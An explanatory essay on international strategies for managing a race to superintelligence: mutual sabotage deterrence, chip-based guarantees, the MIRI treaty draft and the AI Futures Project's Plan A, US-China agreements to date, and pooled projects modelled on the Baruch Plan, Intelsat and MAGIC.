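Some American strategists want the United States to prepare for a possible attack on a Chinese AGI project. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that American officials rehearse a crisis over such a project to work out when and how they might act against it. Planning would not commit the United States to act, but China would have to allow for the possibility that it would.

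*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race to superintelligence will lead to conflict. Some other answers don't rely on threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than race or limit progress. In the model, a state that is confident it could withstand its rival's AI expects a smaller fall in its chances, so it has less reason to attack. But resilience also protects a project that others may have good reason to stop.

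### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

The case for a preventive attack depends on the danger of a decisive strategic advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to give a state such an advantage over a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons.

Before 1945, Fearon writes, a state's safety from invasion depended on its allies and the size of its armed forces and economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion without a great power's help. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling, in which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting risk and the side that cares more may bid higher. An AI-driven economic boom would help a state more in the older kind of war than in a nuclear crisis.

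To escape this situation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores and hitting them together, in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. If the operation had 1,000 independent steps that all had to succeed, and each were 99.9% reliable, it would have a 37% chance of success. At 99.99% reliability the chance would be 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. Fearon expects a state facing an almost perfect defence to add decoys, change how it delivers its weapons and disconnect their controls from outside networks. He acknowledges that some of these countermeasures would themselves be dangerous.

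Fearon also doubts that brilliant designs would quickly become military power. Building factories, training troops and settling thousands of small conflicts between organisations takes time, during which the other side can react. CNAS likewise thinks that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja care less about any single weapon than about the ability to keep inventing new ones faster than anybody else. Fearon answers that even very intelligent machines are limited in what they can predict or organise. He admits that he would have no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but regards that as fanciful.

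Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that the first state to reach AGI could invade or disarm its nuclear rivals, but weaker against slower kinds of defeat. Delaney counts China as having lost its power if it is no longer a great power, and nuclear weapons cannot stop a country from falling far behind economically. Fearon also takes no position on loss of control, which remains a reason to stop a reckless project even if nobody could use it to win a war.

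None of this should reassure most weaker states, because they have no nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AGI to help its owners seize or defend territory in conflicts with non-nuclear opponents. A balance between the United States and China could therefore be quite stable while both became much stronger relative to everyone else.

Leaders can also be wrong about what is possible, and Mueller stresses that whether they attack depends on what they believe. Delaney thinks dozens of warheads would probably survive an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, yet he sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power. If Fearon is right, the best thing a government can do for stability may be to make sure that both it and its rival believe their own nuclear forces are safe.

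### Building the balance into chips

States might also keep each other in check without an attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that each AI chip carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has done and enforce rules on what it may do. The uses they consider include guarantees that preserve the balance of power.

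One such guarantee is a cap on the compute used in any single training run. If one state had 75% of all compute and its rival had 15%, the chips could block any run that used more than 15%. The two states' largest runs would then be equal, although the leading state could still do five of them at once. A lower cap would slow frontier development in both states without reducing the leader's advantage in everyday use of AI.

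Another is a mutual veto, whose effect depends on what it covers. If every large training run needs the other state's approval, either state can halt the other's frontier work. If every change to the rules needs approval, either can keep the old rules in force. Caps become less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a state that benefited from the old cap would need only to veto a lower one. Aarne and Petrie's options for such agreements include rules that expire unless the parties renew them, and a basic set of rules that remains in force if they cannot agree. The party happiest with the basic set will have the strongest position in every later negotiation.

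A veto built into chips would be reversible and would not kill anyone, so a state could use it on weaker evidence than it would want for sabotage. But a hidden flaw might let one side use the veto as a weapon, switching off the other's chips for reasons unrelated to safety. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply one of two guard processors, with the chip locking if the two disagree. Other countries could trust this arrangement as long as they did not expect the two blocs to collude, but some of them do fear collusion.

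Rivals would need to cooperate closely to design and install such chips, but MAIM's main attraction was that it needed so little cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept verification because the alternative is mutual sabotage. That may happen, though a few acts of sabotage could just as well leave neither side willing to put the other's components in its data centres.

### Deterrence held by many states

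If only two powers can stop dangerous projects, other states have to trust both. A more ambitious proposal, multi-sovereign deterrence, would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites under an international organisation. Each member state would have its own means of watching the sites and halting dangerous work. Most of these means would be collective off-switches, and a single state would intervene only as a last resort. The members could also stop the organisation if it abused its power.

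Giving more states the power to halt AI projects would make a dangerous project harder to hide, but would also make it easier to stop a harmless one by mistake. Suppose each state can halt a project alone, and independently has a 5% chance a year of doing so wrongly and a 50% chance of recognising a real danger. With two states, the chance of a false halt is about 10% a year, and the chance that both miss a real danger is 25%. With twenty, they almost never all miss a real danger, but the chance of a false halt rises to 64% a year.

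If at least five of the twenty states had to agree, the chance of a false halt would fall below 1%, and the group would still catch more than 99% of real dangers. These figures assume that the states judge independently, but allies that rely on the same intelligence service do not, so their five votes might all reflect the same judgment. The rule also works only if no member can act alone. Keeping unilateral intervention as a last resort would again let one state's mistake cause a false halt.

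France, Britain and the European Union could try to start such a scheme, but they have little of the compute it would have to control. Their threats would carry less weight than those of China or the United States. If a state announced a threshold for intervention and then did nothing when it was crossed, it would weaken other states' threats as well as its own.

### The undeclared run under mutual deterrence

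In the test case, the leading state suspects that its rival, with 15% of the world's compute, is conducting a large undeclared training run. It has no right to inspect the site, so it relies on its spies. Suppose they raise the alarm for 90% of real bids for dominance and 10% of harmless runs, and that one large run in ten is a real bid. Out of 100 large runs, they would raise 18 alarms, and nine of those would be false even though the intelligence is good.

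The leading state could begin with a warning and a small cyber operation. If the rival's training run was a real bid for dominance, the rival might stop or negotiate. If it was harmless, the rival loses some work, discovers an intruder in its systems, and has a reason to move its next project somewhere better protected.

The rival could also retaliate. If each side disabled half of the other's compute, the leading state would fall from 75 units to 37.5 and the rival from 15 to 7.5. The leader would still have five times as much, but it would have lost far more in absolute terms, and a state that expects to lose the race anyway may accept that exchange. The threat of retaliation therefore restrains the leading state as well. The leader's own largest training runs would look at least as alarming to the rival, which could call them a bid for dominance with equal justification.

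If both states had installed chips with a mutual veto, the leading state could prevent the run by refusing approval. But an undeclared run would probably use chips that lacked the mechanism. If half of the rival's chips were older, the rival would still have 7.5% of the world's compute that no one could veto.

The states with the remaining 10% would have no part in the decision to attack. Their share of the compute still working would rise to 18% (10 units out of 55). But many of their companies and public services run on data centres belonging to the two powers, and would fail when those data centres did.

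## Treaties that limit development, and what the United States and China have agreed

States that deter each other have to guess what their rivals are building and which step would provoke an attack. A treaty replaces some of that guesswork with written limits. It specifies the parties, the activity they limit, the threshold at which the limit applies, any exceptions, the penalties for violations and how a party can withdraw.

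The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had most of these parts in a simple form. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, with an exception for peaceful explosions. The treaty set no penalties, so a side that suspected the other of cheating could do little except protest or withdraw.

Frontier AI has no measure as good as kilotons are for nuclear explosions. Governments would like to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its capabilities before it is trained. The size of the training run is easier to define and check, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

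### Two drafts

The most complete treaty text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

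In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to slow AI progress rather than halt it. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is written as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

| Part | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
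|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China govern; others may join | The United States and China first; others join later with little or no vote |
| Limit | Size of training runs; research into stronger AI and better chips | Speed at which capability grows; secrecy about research |
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; permission needed above 10²² | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
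| Exceptions | Existing models; approved uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Commercial models below the ceiling |
| Penalties | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of the violator's data centres, at the cost of one's own |
| Exit | 12 months' notice; the leaver gives up its large chip clusters | Both sides lose their data centres if the deal collapses |

### What each draft halts and permits

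Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above a limit lower than the compute used for the leading models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the proposed limit. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to officials, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

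Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, which limits what someone could train on chips kept at home. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could take 81 days to train a model as capable as one that originally required 10²⁴ FLOP.

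The draft also restricts research that would erode its limit on training. Governments would ban or supervise work on better training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. They concede that a few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, which makes the research ban the hardest part of the draft to check.

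Plan A takes almost the opposite view of research. After a temporary pause in training, companies would publish their algorithms and let outsiders study their models, but not download the parameters. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo contrasts this with the present, when AI projects keep their work secret for competitive reasons. Openness would let rivals and independent experts object to dangerous work early. It would also spread capability among several companies and countries, so that none gets far ahead. The plan still prohibits what *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* calls "rapid intelligence explosions", the same AI-run research that MAIM is meant to deter.

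Training would then continue in monitored data centres, and both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. They would then use these systems for some years to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains why the group does not want a longer halt. Arms control agreements tend to fall apart, and training gets cheaper until anyone can do it. Some chips will also stay hidden, since the plan assumes that the parties would find 98.5% of all chips. If China owned a tenth of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents and hid 1.5% of its share, it would have about 26,000 hidden H100-equivalents. With no loss of efficiency,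 these could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 hours and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 45 days.

Neither draft can therefore rule out a large secret run, so each is designed so that one such run would not be enough. Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban, which would leave the cheater with old methods. Under Plan A, the cheater could use the latest published methods but would have far less compute than it needed. A defender of the plan in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, but this is a forecast of a process nobody has observed.

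Publication is the riskiest part of Plan A if a much more efficient algorithm remains undiscovered. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that researchers will probably find a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and that under Plan A everybody would then have it. He would restrict advanced AI work to researchers with a security clearance, have officials from both countries watch them, and punish them for spreading what they learn. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and each could secretly use it. A third doubted the danger because most algorithmic progress so far has depended on large amounts of compute. Past progress is a reasonable guide to methods like today's, but a weak one to the kind of new approach that worries the first reader.

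### When the parties disagree

Scher and colleagues would put the treaty under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act only when both countries agreed, and either one could veto a decision by the technical staff who run the treaty day to day. The technical director could lower a limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the council approved.

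The effect of a deadlock depends on what the two powers disagree about. A training run cannot take place unless inspectors from both approve it, and the limit stays where it is if they disagree about raising it. These results are safe if the aim is to prevent superintelligence. But if the powers disagree about whether one of them has cheated, the council cannot order an inspection or a penalty.

Plan A has no council of this kind, because each government would regulate its own companies. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators approve of this, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

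*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026 or soon after, objects that an agreement should leave less room for such contests of strength, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would accept a better idea. He thought that even without a better idea, transparency and the threat of destroying compute would improve on the present situation. That may be true once a deal is in force, but a government deciding whether to sign would want to know how it could win a dispute without risking its economy. Scher and colleagues' draft is only a little better on this point.

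### Breaking the deal and leaving it

Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. It would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, unless time was short, and publish its reasons and the conditions on which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. This would make mutual deterrence part of international law. The explicit conditions might prevent some misunderstandings, but a nuclear power whose data centres were attacked might still break its promise and retaliate.

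A party could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and any equipment for making advanced chips. The two leading states might compel a small country to do this, but nobody could compel the United States without risking a war. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently turn off the other's chips.

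Plan A proposes a deal based on mutual vulnerability. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's compute is within easy reach of the other's forces. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received coded messages from the other. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's compute, but would expect to lose its own in return.

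The plan needs an arrangement like this because it allows both countries to build far more data centres than they have today. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed and this compute survived, the race could resume at a much higher speed. In some circumstances the result would be worse than having no deal. Scher and colleagues' treaty avoids most of this danger by letting the council cap the production of new chips.

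As with MAIM, the warning signs would be ambiguous, so each government would suspect that the other might use the switch for unrelated reasons. The critique of Plan A observes that a country whose economy relied less on AI might gain from destroying everybody's compute. A government that expected the other to do this would hesitate to move its data centres to Mongolia.

The AI Futures Project itself estimates that Plan A would have about a 48% chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. If Scher and colleagues' treaty faced the same risk, it would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years intact and a 14% chance of lasting 30. Their treaty could be sturdier, because the parties would have fewer new systems to argue about, or more fragile, because they would have to give up more. Either way, if a halt needs decades to succeed, the parties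 will probably have to renew it after several crises.

### What the limits would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would deprive the world of useful AI, end the American lead, and cost industry and financial markets a lot of money. Inspectors might also learn secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Governments could abuse their authority to track chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power much more.

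Plan A is meant to deliver most of the benefits of AI after a delay. Alexander imagines economies that more than double each year in the 2030s, which is the most speculative part of the plan. The drawbacks would come sooner. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the plan's authors, accepts that AI companies would earn significantly less. Ordinary users would lose privacy, because both governments need to monitor what the chips are doing. According to the critique, the plan guarantees deletion of users' data on only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, and allows up to 100 billion without that protection. The author who replied said that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power were private.

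### The gap between the partners

A treaty can make both states better off and still fail because one of them gains more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco raised this objection in 1988 against scholars who expected states to cooperate whenever both would benefit. He wrote a state's payoff as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is what the state itself gets, W is what its partner gets, and k is how much it minds the gap between them.

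Suppose that the United States would get 6 without a deal and China 3, and that each country's payoff is what it gets plus k times its lead over the other, which is negative for the country behind. A deal that narrows the American lead gives the United States 8 and China 7. The American payoff changes from 6 + 3k to 8 + k, so the United States refuses if k is above 1. A deal that widens the American lead gives the United States 9 and China 4. China's payoff changes from 3 − 3k to 4 − 5k, so China refuses if k is above 0.5. Either deal would give both countries more than they would get without one.

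In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman finds this problem in Plan A. The plan would give China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. These terms make the deal attractive to Beijing but are also the most likely to make Washington reject it. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the treaty as containment.

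Grieco's formula leaves room for a deal. If the United States got 8 and China 5, the gap would stay at 3 and each would gain 2, whatever the value of k. But the two governments would have to agree on how large the gap would have been without a treaty. If Washington expects its lead to double and Beijing expects it to disappear, and both care a great deal about the gap, no division will satisfy them both. They may well disagree this way. The critique of Plan A puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else.

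Robert Powell replied to Grieco in 1991 that states mind a gap in gains because they fear that a partner will use its larger gain against them later. When using force would do a state more harm than good, the gap matters little and states can cooperate. When an advantage would let a state use force with little loss to itself, others have good reason to refuse even a deal that would benefit them. In Grieco's terms, k, the weight a state gives to the gap, depends on what its partner could do with a lead.

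Powell's reply both helps and hurts the case for a treaty. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners from a state with AGI, Washington and Beijing have less reason to worry about who gains more. But some people want a treaty because they think superintelligence would be decisive, and in that case k would be very high. A low limit on training might solve this problem by keeping both states from building anything decisive. Under Plan A, both would approach decisive capabilities together, and small differences could compound. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow nine times as much as China's over ten years. The plan would confine such growth to special zones that both sides monitor, so they would have to agree on those zones too.

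Even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would not treat the United States and China equally. The United States would give up hope of extending its lead, but it could still run its best existing models on several times as much compute as China has. Each government could therefore complain that the other had got better terms.

Plan A's reply to the other critique, which also applies here, is that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States will become keener if China catches up. That is plausible, but China would then become more reluctant, and both have to sign. The best time for a deal may be when neither is confident of winning.

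Friedman also objects to the plan's method, which the legal publication Lawfare describes as "scenario scrutiny", or working out in detail how a policy might unfold. The scenario assumes that the American president makes good decisions, so it tests whether China would agree but not whether the United States would. A real president would need Congress, the courts and private owners of data centres to go along. Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect. According to Friedman, the plan has only a 3–15% chance of happening by its own estimate. Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side can take back.

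Vaynman and Volpe's objection to arms control, that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, applies to both drafts. The drafts avoid having to distinguish them by covering all large groups of chips, whatever their purpose, but this means foreign inspectors must also monitor military computing. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at those sites.

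### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge set up no inspections and did not limit AI development. Both governments gave up little by making it, since neither had announced any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Scher and colleagues still see the pledge as a basis for further agreement, and their path to a treaty begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders.

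At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, but the talks concern existing AI. The fact sheet did not define an incident or specify what each side would tell the other.

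Several experts suggested definitions to VOA, the American international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent that broke into websites in either country could be a reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. A government cannot use the channel to discuss an incident it has not heard about, and Australia waited three months to hear of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics service.

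Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their relationship. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This disagreement about the future gap is what makes it so difficult to agree on a limit on development.

Trump and Xi met again in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to VOA, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so there is no text defining what counts as a military decision or whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation within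 seconds is involved enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding but warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says the Chinese armed forces have sought AI to decide faster than their opponents.

None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to watch it". He faces some pressure at home. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

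China expresses more support for international rules but has not offered to slow down either. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, and opposes barriers that hold others back. Friedman reads official Chinese policy as supporting AI safety while firmly committed to sovereignty, development and home-grown technology. Beijing could accept talks, common tests and a hotline under that policy, but it would find it much harder to accept a limit on development that it would reach while still behind.

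Of the treaty parts set out above, the United States and China have little beyond the parties themselves. They have not named an activity in AI development to limit, so the questions of threshold, penalty and exit have not come up. Their dialogue may still be useful, because each government can learn what the other fears, and in a trust dilemma that information can change what they do. But neither could rely on the other's restraint without several further steps, such as advance notice of large training runs.

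### The undeclared run under a treaty

Suppose both states in the test case belong to Scher and colleagues' treaty. The leading state reports its suspicion, and the rival has 36 hours to acknowledge the report and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the leading state can request an inspection, and inspectors must have access within 24 hours of the council's approval. They could reach the site about six days after the report. A run on 100,000 H100 chips at full efficiency would break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, but after six days it would be only halfway to 10²⁶. The inspectors would arrive after the violation, but they might still stop the run before it became dangerous.

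However, the rival sits on the council and can veto the inspection. Its refusal would at least be informative. Suppose that half of the leading state's alarms are false, as in the case of mutual deterrence, and that an innocent rival agrees to an inspection 80% of the time and a guilty one 20% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a real bid for dominance from 50% to 80%, while consent lowers it to 20% before the inspection begins. These percentages are invented, and an innocent state may also refuse to protect military secrets at the site. If the leading state still believes its rival is seeking dominance, it can turn to sanctions or an attack, as it could have done without a treaty, but it will have a better case to put to others.

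The same rules apply to the leading state. The treaty allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, whether it has 15% of the world's compute or 75%. A suspicious rival could therefore check a much smaller share of the leader's data centres than the leader could check of the rival's.

Under Plan A, auditors would see any large run in a declared data centre, so the suspected run must be on hidden chips. The leading state could respond by destroying the rival's declared compute, but it would expect to lose its own. It would lose five times as much compute as the rival to punish a run that may be harmless, and the hidden chips would survive. If the rival had cheated and the leading state had not, only the rival would still have a working cluster. The threat to destroy declared compute therefore suits an open breach, such as a government seizing its data centres, better than a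 secret one.

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the states with the remaining 10% could request an inspection but could not vote on it. Both the requesting state and the inspected state must accept the inspectors, which gives neutral countries a chance to supply them. However, these inspectors would not be sent if the two powers blocked each other.

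## Building frontier AI jointly under one international body

Under pooling, states give a common body the right to build or own the dangerous technology. By contrast, a treaty that limits national projects leaves the chips, the models and the people who can build them under national control.

How much a state gives up depends on the kind of body. In a joint research project such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, members share equipment that none would buy alone, and each stays free to do the same work at home. A monopoly also bans the same work anywhere else. A commercial consortium sells a service and divides costs, profits and votes among its investors, and it may or may not hold a monopoly.

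People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts. The European Union applies the phrase to its planned data centres, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that the programme may exclude Switzerland, where CERN is based. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that in October 2026 CERN itself agreed to build a model for physics with the French developer Mistral. These projects may benefit science, but they do little to curb a race because they don't stop anyone from training a frontier model elsewhere.

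### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an international monopoly on the dangerous parts of nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how the plan came about and why it failed. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own everything that could lead to a bomb.

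The Authority would run all uranium mines and refineries and take over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Countries could still operate power stations under licence, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons. The Authority would spread its own plants over several countries so that, if it collapsed, no single state would end up with all of them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch first changed the plan to leave mining and refining to private industry and to demand "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly by atomic attack. He also insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

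The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered within days with his own plan. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty's entry into force, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own laws. The United States, the only state that had atomic bombs, refused.

Baruch made the veto the centre of the dispute, but several Americans told him it hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, a veto would not stop the others from doing whatever they thought necessary, including going to war.

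The order of the steps mattered much more. The Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey first, while the United States could keep making bombs and hand them over only at the end. The United States could have learned what it wanted to know and then backed out, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

Suppose that the completed plan was worth 10 to the Soviet Union, that building its own bomb in secret was worth 6, and that building one after the Americans had seen its sites was worth 3. If f is the chance that the United States would complete the plan, joining was worth

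10f + 3(1 − f) = 3 + 7f

which is more than 6 only if f is above 43%. These figures are invented and probably too kind to the plan. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept international control on any terms, and he had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945.

In December 1946 the plan got ten votes in favour. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years later.

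Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because it had so many causes. American officials wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and many expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to attack the Soviet Union. A Soviet adviser predicted that any international authority would in practice be American. Better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, though equal military strength might have made a bargain easier.

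AI offers a better chance in this last respect, since the United States and China both already build advanced models. But private companies develop AI and earn a lot of money from it, and it has caused nothing as frightening as the destruction of Hiroshima. A handover would also be harder to verify. The Authority would have known whether it had received the plants at Hanford, but a state that gives its best model to a joint body can secretly keep a copy.

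### Intelsat: dominance written into rules

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States put communications satellites, a technology it dominated, under a joint body. The United States could have built a worldwide system alone, but it wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run the system. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and in return they got a share of the earnings and free access to the technical data. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system.

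Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 61%. Later members could take no more than 17% of the votes between them, and all founders would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (Forethought gives the opening share as 60.1%, but that figure would have allowed a fall to 49.9%.)

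The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The Europeans could delay those decisions but not prevent them if Canada, Japan and Australia all sided with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

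The founders had agreed from the start to renegotiate these terms. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took the management away from COMSAT. Intelsat had worldwide coverage by then and remained an intergovernmental body until its privatisation in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes accept rules that limit it, and even tighter rules later. But everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate valuable to the allies. If a lead in AI grows instead, the leading state will be stronger at the second negotiation than at the first. Armed forces also had their own satellites, so the United States could join Intelsat without sharing its most sensitive systems. Keeping sensitive systems separate would be much harder in a general-purpose AI project.

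### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to a project that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Taiwan would be left out of the founding group to make that easier.

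The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% of the shares would go to all countries in good standing, including non-members that agreed to stop training frontier models. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its parameters would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need another 14.7% of the votes, not much more than it needed at Intelsat. The founders' agreement is the stronger check, because any four of the nine could block a decision. In Belfield's allied project, by contrast, the United States would consult its partners but make the decisions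 itself.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would be able to shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted parameters, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because once the founders have decrypted a model to use it, whoever guards the building has the best chance of copying it.

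The project would hire existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This is meant to give it a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. The plan is risky because larger runs would bring those moments closer, and the members might not then agree to slow down. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively and expects many of the details to be wrong.

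### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a stricter monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI. Its members would prohibit training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere else and require cloud companies to enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues later chose the same threshold for their treaty, but they would halt such work altogether instead of allowing it at one institution.

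MAGIC would begin with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would move on to stronger systems only after succeeding, and would proceed slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove them safe. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for medical research, which it could share with all members at little cost. Many countries would join the ban, but only carefully selected researchers would see the most advanced work.

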